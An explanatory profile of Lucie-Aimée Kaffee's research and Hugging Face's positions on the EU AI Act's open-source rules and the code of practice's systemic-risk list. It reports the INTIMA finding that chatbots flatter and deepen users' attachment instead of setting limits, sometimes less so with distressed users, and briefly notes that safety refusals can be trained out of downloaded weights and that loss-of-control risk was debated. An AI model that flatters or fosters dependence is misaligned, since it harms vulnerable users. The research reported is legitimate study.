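# Lucie-Aimée Kaffee on the EU AI Act and open-source AI

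## Who is Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, and what has she researched?

Lucie-Aimée Kaffee is a computer scientist who leads EU policy at Hugging Face, the company whose website developers use to publish and download most open AI models. Her policy work centres on how European rules should treat models that anyone can download. Once people have their own copies of a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it or see what they do with it. Hugging Face's business depends on this kind of sharing, so Kaffee is an interested party in the debate over these rules as well as a researcher.

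### The rules in question

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One part covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Large language models are the typical example. The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Stricter duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps that make up training.

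The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the GPAI rules. Providers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Kaffee commented on its drafts. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

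An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data are known. To count as open-source under the Act, a model also needs a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. A model with public weights but a licence that forbids some uses is therefore open-weight but not open-source. The difference matters legally because the Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties if the models meet its conditions.

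### From Wikidata to Hugging Face

Kaffee came to policy from work on Wikipedia. According to STM's *Lucie Kaffee*, a profile from her doctoral years, she worked on the Wikidata team at Wikimedia Deutschland, then researched multilingual structured data and its use in small Wikipedias for her PhD at the University of Southampton. She also held a research fellowship at TIB Hannover. According to a later speaker biography, Ingeniøren's *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, she completed her PhD in computer science and held posts at the University of Copenhagen and the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) in Germany. Her 2025 papers list her affiliation as Hugging Face, and WeAreDevelopers' *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, a profile online in August 2026, still lists her as EU Policy Lead and Applied Researcher.

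Kaffee's double title fits Hugging Face's description of its policy work as rooted in the expertise of its researchers and developers rather than in a communications department. In her Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, research and policy share the aim of using openness, transparency and community-driven development to make AI systems, and the policies that shape them, more democratic and accountable.

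Kaffee started at Wikidata, a shared database of facts that volunteers edit. Each thing in it, such as a town or a band, has a number and labels in different languages, and so does each property that can link two things. A fact is a triple of subject, property and object. An editor who speaks only English can link the Beatles to the United Kingdom through "country of origin", and an Esperanto reader will see the same fact in Esperanto because the labels already exist.

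In 2018, English Wikipedia had about 5.5 million articles and 129,000 active users. Arabic, the fifth most spoken language in the world, had 541,000 articles and fewer than 8,000 active users, and Esperanto had 242,000 articles and under 3,000 active users. Kaffee, Vougiouklis and Simperl explain in *Using Natural Language Generation to Bootstrap Missing Wikipedia Articles* that a shortage of editors perpetuates itself, because fewer editors means less quality control, which makes the site less attractive to the readers who might become editors.

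Kaffee's 2016 bachelor's thesis was about the ArticlePlaceholder, a partial remedy for missing Wikipedia articles. When a reader looks for a topic that has a Wikidata entry but no article in their language, the tool shows the entry's facts in a table. By 2018, eleven small Wikipedias were using it.

### Turning facts into sentences

Because a table is a poor substitute for an article, Kaffee, Elsahar and colleagues next built a neural network to write an article's opening sentence. *Learning to Generate Wikipedia Summaries for Underserved Languages from Wikidata* (2018) describes this work in Arabic and Esperanto. They picked Esperanto as an easy, regular language and Arabic as a hard one, with many more word forms to learn.

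Their worked example is Floridia, an Italian town. Wikidata holds the facts that Floridia's state is Italy and that Floridia is a municipality of Italy. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns each fact into a list of numbers and merges the lists into one that stands for the whole set. The second half, the decoder, starts from that list and picks one word at a time, so that the probability of a sentence Y given the facts F is a product:

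p(Y | F) = p(y₁ | F) × p(y₂ | y₁, F) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, F) × …

Training adjusts the network to make the first sentences of existing articles as probable as possible. There were 255,741 such sentences in Arabic and 126,714 in Esperanto. For Floridia, the Esperanto output is "Floridia estas komunumo de Italio" ("Floridia is a municipality of Italy").

Rare names are hard for a network to learn from a small Wikipedia because they appear so seldom. Kaffee and colleagues therefore replaced them in the training sentences with a placeholder for the property that connects them to the topic. The network learns to write "municipality of" followed by the placeholder for "state", and a last step replaces the placeholder with Wikidata's label for that state. In principle, the system can then name a country that did not appear in its training sentences.

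The scores in this first paper were all computed automatically. BLEU-4 measures how much a generated sentence overlaps with the one Wikipedia editors wrote, comparing sequences of up to four words. In Arabic, the network scored 39.5, against 32.5 for the best competing program, which reuses the sentence of the most similar known item as a template. In Esperanto, the network's lead was smaller, 35.0 to 32.4, and the template program scored higher on single-word overlap. The placeholders added only 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.1 in Esperanto on the test data.

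Such scores don't measure whether a Wikipedian would want the sentence. To find out, Kaffee, Elsahar and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the (Language) Gap*, tested a closely related system with the communities. They showed 27 readers in each language a mix of generated sentences, real Wikipedia sentences and news sentences, and asked them to rate each sentence's fluency from 0 to 6 and say whether it could come from Wikipedia.

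| Sentences | Arabic fluency | Could be Wikipedia | Esperanto fluency | Could be Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4.7 | 77% | 4.5 | 69% |
| Wikipedia | 4.6 | 74% | 4.9 | 84% |
| News | 5.3 | 35% | 4.2 | 52% |

Active editors then wrote a short opening paragraph after receiving a generated sentence and its facts, which they could copy or ignore. Kaffee and colleagues added up the lengths of copied runs of at least three words and divided the total by the length of the generated sentence. They counted a score of 0.66 or more as reuse of the whole sentence, and a score from 0.33 up to 0.66 as partial reuse. Editors reused 79% of the Arabic sentences in whole or in part. For Esperanto, the researchers report 93%, though their categories add up to nearly 95%. Whole reuse was much more common in Esperanto (79%) than in Arabic (45%), mainly because the Arabic output had more gaps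 where the network lacked a word.

These numbers are encouraging but come from very few people. Seven Arabic and eight Esperanto editors produced all 71 edited texts, and only a handful of the readers rated at least half of the sentences. Copying is also weak evidence of quality, as a later study by Kaffee and colleagues showed. The researchers interviewed editors from six language communities, including Swedish, Persian and Ukrainian. The editors worked around the gaps but did not check the text for correctness or ask where it came from, and many assumed a source inside Wikimedia. The researchers called for more work on how to tell people about the origin of machine-written text.

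The engineering is now out of date. The network had a vocabulary of 15,000 words and names in Esperanto and 25,000 in Arabic, and it needed separate training for each language. A current chatbot can write such a sentence in either language without special preparation. The finding that editors trusted fluent text is the part of the work that remains most relevant today.

Wikipedia editors also debate in public whether to delete articles, and there they do have to give reasons. They are supposed to base their votes on written policies, such as the rule that a topic must be notable. For *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023) collected deletion debates from the English, German and Turkish editions, going back to 2005 or 2006. Only 20% of English comments named a policy, and as few as 2% of German and Turkish ones did. They also trained models to predict an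 editor's vote and the matching policy together, so that an administrator or the person whose article was deleted could see the basis for a decision. Identifying the policy is hard even for people. Choosing from 94 policies, one annotator who knew English Wikipedia well picked the same one as the original editor in 55 of 100 comments.

### Research that others can misuse

The same year, in *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people in her own field, natural language processing (NLP), what they do about the risk that somebody will use their code, data or models to hurt people. NLP researchers build software for human language and give away much of what they make. The paper also touches on the subject of Kaffee's later job. It cites the draft AI Act, which would require producers of large language models to describe foreseeable misuse, and acknowledges that wider access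 to models means less control over their use.

The survey was an anonymous online form with 23 questions, open from April to the end of June 2022 and advertised on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who began it, 48 finished, and the analysis uses only those 48. About 77% of them called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, the largest group, 31.8%, said they took no steps, while 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to abuse. Others wrote ethics statements or restricted access to their work, which the authors note also shuts out legitimate users. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

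Respondents had also seen a first definition of dual use. A slight majority agreed with it, but most found it vague, so the authors wrote a new one: "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". This definition excludes unintended harm, such as a translation program reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes harm from work whose main purpose the authors already regard as harmful, such as software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

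The authors count only "violence" as harm, and they separate it from "sanction", which is force that those in power regard as justified. This distinction is less clear for government surveillance, one of the misuses that respondents feared most, because governments often regard it as justified. The checklist that accompanies the definition still covers such surveillance.

That checklist has eight questions and is short enough to attach to the ethics forms that NLP conferences already require. The first is whether the researchers have stated the intended use of what they made. Four more cover whether it could be used for surveillance, military purposes, the oppression of marginalised groups, or deliberate manipulation such as disinformation. The remaining three are about preventing misuse: whether the researchers used available resources to limit it, whether their institution trained them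 in the subject, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the result. A researcher can answer "yes" to every question about possible harm and still publish. Kaffee and colleagues accept this and call checklists a starting point for discussion.

The survey had only 48 respondents. Even in a random sample of that size, a figure like 46% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and this sample was not random. Nearly all respondents worked in Europe or North America, with three in Asia and one in Africa, and the authors expect that people who already cared about misuse were more likely to finish the form. If that is right, the survey overstates concern, and the share of the whole field that does nothing is probably higher than 31.8%. A gap between worry and action is believable on this evidence, but the survey can't establish its size.

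### What chatbots assume about their users

At Hugging Face, Kaffee has continued to publish experiments, now on finished chatbots. She wrote in a post there that people often start speaking French to her when she introduces herself. Language models also guess users' cultural backgrounds from their names, and *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025), on which Kaffee is third of four authors, measured how often. A chatbot can get a user's name from a CV, an email it helps to write or its stored memory of earlier chats, and it usually has little other evidence of the user's background.

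The researchers tested five models (Aya, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4o-mini) with 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. The main averages cover the first four models, which are open-weight. The researchers told each model the user's name, then asked an everyday question about food, clothing or traditions that did not mention any culture. Another language model judged whether the first suggestion in the answer came from the culture that the name suggested. Because the models favour some cultures even with no name in the prompt, the researchers also asked the same questions without names and subtracted that result.

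For clothing, culture-specific answers rose from 0.1% to 5% on average when a name was given, and for traditions from 6.1% to 9.8%. Japanese, Korean, Indian and American names had much stronger effects, with values between 20% and 35%. For Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names, some models gave fewer matching suggestions than with no name. When several countries share a name, the answers can favour one of them. For "Maria", 11.5% of answers leaned towards Mexico and 0.8% towards Portugal. The authors call this flattening, because the model falls back on whichever culture dominates its training data.

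The judging model agreed with human annotators in 91% of 300 test cases. The 9% error rate is larger than most of the average effects, and the subtraction removes only mistakes that occur equally with and without a name. The remaining errors matter little for the large effects for Japan and Korea, but they make the small ones less certain. The study also treats each country as one culture and uses only English prompts. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of signalling a user's background to seven models and found that the choice of signal can change the conclusions about bias. This weakens the names study as a measure of how models treat Koreans or Mexicans in general, but has less bearing on its narrower finding that a name alone can shift the answer.

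*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how chatbots respond to users' emotional attachment. Kaffee and her colleagues started from 53 Reddit posts in which people described a chatbot as a companion, sorted the behaviour in them into 31 types, and had three language models write 368 test messages to match. They sent these to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet. All four gave more replies that deepen the bond (flattery, talk of feelings, invitations to keep chatting) than replies that set limits, for instance by pointing the user to other people. Gemma-3 showed this tendency most and Phi-4 least.

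The authors' most worrying conclusion is that models set fewer limits when users are most vulnerable, but their results support this only for some models. Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist a user's romantic framing, yet it and Gemma-3 set the fewest limits when users disclosed distress. o3-mini did comparatively well on those same messages. A single AI judge graded one reply per message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the ten INTIMA measures with a panel of three AI judges, which gave three different grades in only about 1.6% of cases. This is modest reassurance about the scoring, since there were only three possible grades. All four models from 2025 have since had successors.

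## How does the AI Act treat open models, and what is Kaffee's case for them?

Kaffee has co-written two guides to the AI Act for open-source developers. She wrote the first, Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), with her colleagues Bruna Trevelin and Yacine Jernite in December 2024, while officials were still working out much of the detail. A longer guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) by Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee and colleagues, came out on 4 August 2025, two days after the GPAI duties began. It gives the personal views of six people from Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation, rather than their employers' views.

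The later guide could draw on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Which models and developers the rules cover

The Act's definition of GPAI models has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission has added one as an indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 FLOPs, because its abilities are too narrow.

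For ordinary language models, the Commission's guidelines offer a simple approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. Under the formula, a small model can exceed the threshold while a larger one stays below it. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, which is under the threshold. One with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23, which is over it.

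The Act excludes models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, even if they are above the threshold. Osborne and colleagues read this exclusion broadly, telling developers that the Act adds no duties when the work is "primarily aimed" at releasing a model and its data as a scientific artefact, notably in universities and non-profits. "Primarily" is a weaker test than "sole", so a laboratory that publishes a model mainly for science, but also to attract paying partners, would meet the guide's test but perhaps not the Act's.

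The duties also depend on commercial activity. A developer becomes a provider by supplying a model on the EU market in the course of such activity, even free of charge and even from outside the EU. Osborne and colleagues say it is still somewhat open what counts as commercial. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product law, this depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Non-profits can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities normally don't count. Osborne and colleagues also point to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, whose preamble treats free and open-source software as non-commercial if the maker does not monetise it. They concede that this wording probably isn't binding when interpreting the AI Act, so a company that gives away models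 to win customers should not rely on it.

Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market. When it does, the European Commission treats the developer, not the company that runs the repository, as the provider. This is important to Hugging Face, which hosts about two million models, most of them made by other people.

### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must meet the Act's open-source conditions on the licence and on public information, and must not monetise the model. The public information has to cover the model's capabilities and limitations.

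Monetisation includes charging a price, making a model free for academic use but paid for commercial use, and offering it only on the provider's own website with adverts. Requiring users' personal data also counts, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. A company can still give a model away and sell optional support or premium versions.

The licence condition explains why Osborne and colleagues list OLMo 2 as exempt and Llama 3-8B as not exempt. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMo 2 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Meta released Llama 3 under its own licence, which requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for separate permission. Very few companies are that large, but the Commission's guidelines disqualify licences with limits based on user numbers. OLMo 2's training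 data are also public, although the exemption does not require this.

Safety restrictions are harder to classify. The guidelines say a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on crediting the author and redistributing the model. They also permit proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Osborne and colleagues mention this exception but also list "acceptable use restrictions" as disqualifying. A developer who forbids many uses can't tell from either document whether the licence qualifies.

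Meeting the conditions removes some duties and leaves others:

| Duty | Open-source GPAI model | Other GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
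| Public training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Two duties remain because they cover information that an open release leaves out. Anyone can study a published architecture, so separate documentation of it adds little. But published weights do not reveal what data the developer trained on, or whether it respected copyright holders' wishes.

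The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems and banned systems for making non-consensual sexual images. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists no change to the open-source exemption or the FLOPs thresholds among the main changes, so the 2025 guide's advice on these points still appears sound. The 2024 guide is now less reliable. For example, it gave August 2025 as the start of enforcement, which was a year too early.

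In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (2026), Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the exemption is nearly unenforceable because providers declare their own compliance, regulators cannot verify it, and developers outside Europe have little to fear. The claim about verification is too strong, since the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. But the exemption does make enforcement harder. An exempt provider need not have prepared the technical file that an investigator would want to see, and one based outside the EU needs no representative there to answer for it.

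### A worked example: SmolLM3

Hugging Face's own SmolLM3, which the 2025 guide uses to illustrate a training-data summary, shows how the rules fit together. It has about 3 billion parameters and learned from about 11 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOPs

That is twice the indicative threshold of 10^23, and the 30% error the European Commission allows in estimates would not bring it below the threshold. SmolLM3 also generates text and handles many tasks, so it is very likely a GPAI model. Hugging Face is a company, so it would be hard to claim that its activity is non-commercial. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence and public weights, so the exemption should apply, and Hugging Face would only have to provide a copyright policy and a training-data summary. SmolLM3 came out in July 2025, just before the duties began, so Hugging Face has until August 2027 to comply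 with both. It has already published the summary.

The 2024 guide warned that modified models "also need to comply with obligations" but gave no minimum threshold. The Commission has since set one. Someone who fine-tunes SmolLM3, or trains it further for their own purpose, becomes a provider only if they change the model significantly. The indicator of a significant change is further training that uses more than a third of the original computation. For SmolLM3, this is about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, or some 3.7 trillion tokens if the person retrains all the parameters. A billion tokens, already a lot of text for a hobbyist, is about 1/3,700 of that amount.

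If the original model's training compute is unknown and can't be estimated, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOPs, or a third of 10^25 FLOPs for a model with systemic risk. Anyone who exceeds it has to document only their changes and the data they added.

This is a large concession to people who adapt models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads that Kaffee co-led, found a growing layer of such intermediaries. Many of them quantise models, storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any original developer.

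### Open models with systemic risk

A model loses the exemption if it reaches the systemic-risk category. In August 2025, Osborne and colleagues knew of no open-source model in that category. Yet the 2024 guide cited a Stanford study that put eight models above 10^25 FLOPs, and two of them, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, had public weights. Llama's licence has the same kind of user limit as before, so it isn't open-source under the Act. Nemotron is less clear-cut because Nvidia's licence permits commercial use and modification. The 2025 guide doesn't discuss Nemotron.

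Outsiders can't easily establish whether an undisputed example exists in late 2026, because many developers do not publish how much computation they used. A model's total size is a poor guide, because large open models are often mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 40 billion active parameters would need roughly 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOPs. The official count also includes computation used to generate private synthetic training data, but excludes the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from.

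The provider of such a model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The provider could contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as the field progresses. It could not contest it by pointing to its safeguards. Unless the argument about capability succeeded, the provider would have to meet every duty in the table.

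Some of these duties are difficult to combine with an open release. Osborne and colleagues list ways to reduce risk that include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. These two measures work when the provider runs the model on its own servers, but not when other people run their own copies. The provider of an open model would have to rely much more on measures taken before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

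### Openness as digital sovereignty

Kaffee made a political case for open models in her essay *Open Source AI* (June 2025). It defines digital sovereignty as the ability of a state or region to govern its own digital infrastructure, data and technology in line with its laws and values. A country that relies on a closed model can't inspect the training data or correct the model's biases, and it has no guarantee of continued access or stable prices.

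The essay divides sovereignty into four dimensions and argues that openness serves each of them:

- **Data sovereignty** means that a country's laws govern the data generated there. A public body can fine-tune an open model on local data without sending them abroad.
- **Technological sovereignty** means less dependence on outside suppliers. Local researchers can build and maintain models themselves instead of renting access to somebody else's.
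- **Infrastructure sovereignty** means control over the machines that run digital services. An open model can run in a national data centre or, if it is small enough, on modest local hardware.
- **Regulatory sovereignty** means the power to make and enforce rules. Regulators can check whether a transparent model complies with them.

The arguments about data and infrastructure are the strongest because they depend on little more than downloadable weights, although Europe still imports most of its advanced AI chips. Technological sovereignty requires more, because a researcher with only the weights can adapt a model but can't learn how to build the next one. On regulation, the essay's suggestion that open models let people trace how decisions are made goes too far. Anyone can test a model with public weights without asking permission, but the weights are billions of numbers that don't by themselves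 explain an answer.

Two performance claims in the essay also need correcting. It describes OLMo 2 as matching OpenAI's o1-mini, but the Allen Institute's headline comparison was with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model. It also credits OlympicCoder, a small Hugging Face model, with beating "the latest Claude model" on complex coding problems. Hugging Face had reported that OlympicCoder beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems from a programming olympiad, but Anthropic had released Claude 4 by the time the essay appeared. These results show that small open models could do well on particular tests in 2025, but not that they matched the best closed models.

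OlympicCoder is also an awkward example because Hugging Face made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has not published that model's training data. The essay presents OlympicCoder as fully accessible, including the documentation of its training data.

### Objections to the sovereignty case

Critics of open release point out that even if the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model from the market, people keep the copies they have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also remove safeguards, for instance by further training a model that refuses dangerous requests until it complies. This usually takes far less computation than the one-third limit, so the person is unlikely to become a provider under the Act. The European Union acknowledged part of this problem in the preamble to its 2026 amendments. According to the preamble, when users get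 around a system's protections against sexual abuse images, the corrective measures expected of the provider depend partly on how it released the system, for instance as open source.

The sovereignty argument depends on the same permanence that worries safety critics. A European hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government bans exports. In the essay, Kaffee counts this continuity as a benefit without weighing the risk. The benefit plausibly outweighs the risk for a small model like SmolLM3, but that is much less clear for a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Kaffee doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

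Another objection is that Europe could trade dependence on the United States for dependence on China. The download study supports this worry. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States. France had 1.0% and Germany 0.4%, and no other EU country made the top ten.

These shares are rough. More than 57% of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated users or international online groups, which have no country in the data. Downloads are also counted under whoever uploaded that version of a model, so a Chinese model repackaged by an online group may not count as Chinese, and China's real influence is probably larger than 17.1%. Hugging Face downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, although the researchers removed repeat downloads and models with fewer than 200 downloads.

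In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (2025), Kaffee and Longpre, the study's other lead author, describe Europe's share as smaller but more varied, with universities, non-profits and research groups making up more of it than in the United States or China. They call this an under-appreciated strength. They also warn governments against watching only the largest training runs, because the models people build on will influence which languages and cultural assumptions software supports.

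The second point is a persuasive argument about influence, but it is not a reason to drop the 10^25 threshold, which exists to find the most capable models rather than the most popular ones. The claim about Europe is weaker, because variety does not help a ministry that needs a capable model when the best one it can download is Chinese. Still, depending on a downloaded Chinese model differs from depending on an American online service, because the developer cannot switch the model off or read users' data when it runs on isolated local machines. Europe would still rely on China for the next version, and would inherit any political bias or hidden flaw in the current one.

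Checking for such flaws is easier when the training data are known, but fewer developers now disclose their data. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. Kaffee's regulatory argument depends on audits, which are becoming harder as open-weight models spread.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* accepts that open technology can strengthen European sovereignty, but proposes a more selective policy. Governments would prefer European open-weight models where they bring clear benefits, such as in cybersecurity and public services, but would not require openness where closed models are much better. They would also pay to monitor AI incidents and to help businesses and operators of critical infrastructure. This proposal addresses the safety objection more directly than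 Kaffee's essay does, because it plans for misuse that recalling a model cannot prevent.

Hugging Face has also made the sovereignty argument as a company, signing the Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, a November 2025 open letter that set out a five-point plan for EU leaders. Other signatories included Mozilla and the French developer Mistral AI. The European Commission took up the wider theme in June 2026 with its Tech Sovereignty Package and also published an Open Source Strategy. Within weeks, it joined W Social, a European platform whose software is closed-source. Tech Policy Press' *Newsletter July 12 2026* highlighted an article in which the technology writer Megan Kirkwood asked whether this contradicted the Commission's own goals. Using a European supplier reduces dependence on foreign companies, but users of a closed platform cannot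 inspect or modify its software, a freedom Kaffee regards as central to sovereignty.

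## What did Kaffee object to in the code of practice's list of systemic risks?

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but describes them only in general terms. The code of practice turns that description into a list that companies can work through. Kaffee and her colleagues at Hugging Face thought the list included the wrong risks, and that this would hurt small and open developers most.

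### Who wrote the code, and what Hugging Face submitted

The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code and invited comments on each version. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) counts 13 lead scientists and more than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the three drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

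Hugging Face lists comments on all three drafts among its policy papers. Its main argument about systemic risk is in two public posts. The first, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), appeared in December on the account of Yacine Jernite, who had written the underlying submission with Bruna Trevelin. The second, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), appeared in March on Kaffee's account. It names no co-author but gives the company's view. Kaffee added both posts to the company's official list in *Updates on the EU policy docs*, under the username frimelle, and her March post calls the earlier objections "our concerns". She therefore endorsed the December argument, though she may not have written it.

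### The objection to the first draft

The first draft listed six risks:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- the use of AI to automate research

Hugging Face found the risks of cyber offence and discrimination reasonably well grounded. It considered CBRN risks remote and loss of control speculative, and thought manipulation depended too much on context to test in the model alone. It pointed out that automated research is not a harm in itself and could at most make other harms more likely.

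Hugging Face's explanation for the list was that several large developers had already published safety policies on the same topics. The drafters needed companies to sign a voluntary code, so they had a reason to start with risks the companies already accepted. In Hugging Face's view, this let a few firms choose, define and measure the risks without outside scrutiny or scientific agreement. A large company can afford to produce a compliance report even without shared, published methods, but small developers rely on them, and they are hard to build when researchers can't agree how to define a risk.

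The overlap with company policies is weak evidence that the companies shaped the list, because the drafters could have taken most of it from the Act itself. The Act's preamble, which is older than the code, lists CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control, alongside discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

Hugging Face's complaint about what was missing is stronger. It expected much of the harm from GPAI models to be unintentional, as businesses and governments build immature systems into services that millions of people depend on. Its comparison was the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world. It suggested three other categories:

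- careless use in critical settings, such as a global outage after AI-written code fails
- information security problems that come with scale, such as personal data in commercial models becoming useful for military intelligence
- much larger-scale abuse, such as hackers using AI to search huge amounts of data for security holes and leaked secrets

Independent researchers would study these risks, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel. Developers would supply information and apply the findings to their own models.

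The code's chairs read the law differently. In their statement on the final text, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they tie systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this reading, a badly designed benefits system that uses an ordinary model falls outside the category, even if it does great harm. The Act's definition gives each side some support, because it requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities but allows its impact to come from how widely people use the models.

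### One risk accepted, three rejected

The third draft of the code was shorter and clearer. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes two commitments for all GPAI providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. In a March 2025 post, Kaffee praised much of the draft. She welcomed more openness about how companies decide to release a model, evidence standards that take past incidents into account, and less repeated testing of models derived from one already assessed. She most liked the plan for regular updates, because it would let companies focus on present dangers instead of guessing at the technology years ahead.

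The compulsory list had now been cut to cyber offence, CBRN, "harmful manipulation" and loss of control. Kaffee accepted only cyber offence, because it had specific, plausible scenarios of harm that a developer could use to decide what to measure and prevent. Testing might be expensive at first, but in Hugging Face's experience, collaboration lowers the cost.

She rejected the other three for different reasons. On biological weapons, she quoted a study that found no "immediate risk" from current language models and biological tools and called for better ways to study future ones. On manipulation, she saw no convincing evidence that the most advanced models mattered much to online misinformation, and she objected that developers could decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" or as "manipulation". She called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.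 In a footnote, she dismissed the research the drafters cited on loss of control because most of it came from companies that profit when their models seem powerful.

She concluded from this that no developer could prove it had taken proper care, because there was no scientific consensus to measure its work against. Large firms could publish something loosely related to each heading, but open developers could not, since they depend on shared and checkable methods.

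The code takes a precautionary approach to the lack of consensus. A recital in the final safety chapter gives the precautionary principle particular weight where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Providers should also consider where current trends in research and adoption are leading. The experts who worked on this text included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also edited the *International AI Safety Report*. The case for precaution is clearest for an engineered pandemic, because by the time researchers agreed that models could help cause one, it might be too late to prevent it.

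There was also more agreement about remedies than about the risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts, whose fields ranged from AI safety and CBRN to discrimination, judged many of the measures effective and technically feasible. Incident reporting stood out, as did outside audits and risk assessments conducted before release. These are opinions rather than test results, and auditors still need something to measure. But they suggest that developers can take useful measures before scientists agree on how likely a danger is.

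Kaffee also offered a compromise in a footnote. The drafters could move the disputed risks to a secondary list until the next review, two years later, and large developers who worried about those risks could keep funding research on them. Because the third draft made much of the work on secondary risks optional, cyber offence would have been the only risk that every provider had to assess in full.

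### Rights groups wanted a longer list

CDT Europe, a Brussels group that campaigns for human rights in technology policy, had also criticized the first draft for putting speculative dangers ahead of documented ones. It went further than Hugging Face by questioning whether there was clear evidence of added risk even for cyberattacks. It wanted a broader entry on discrimination and new entries for privacy violations and AI-generated sexual abuse images.

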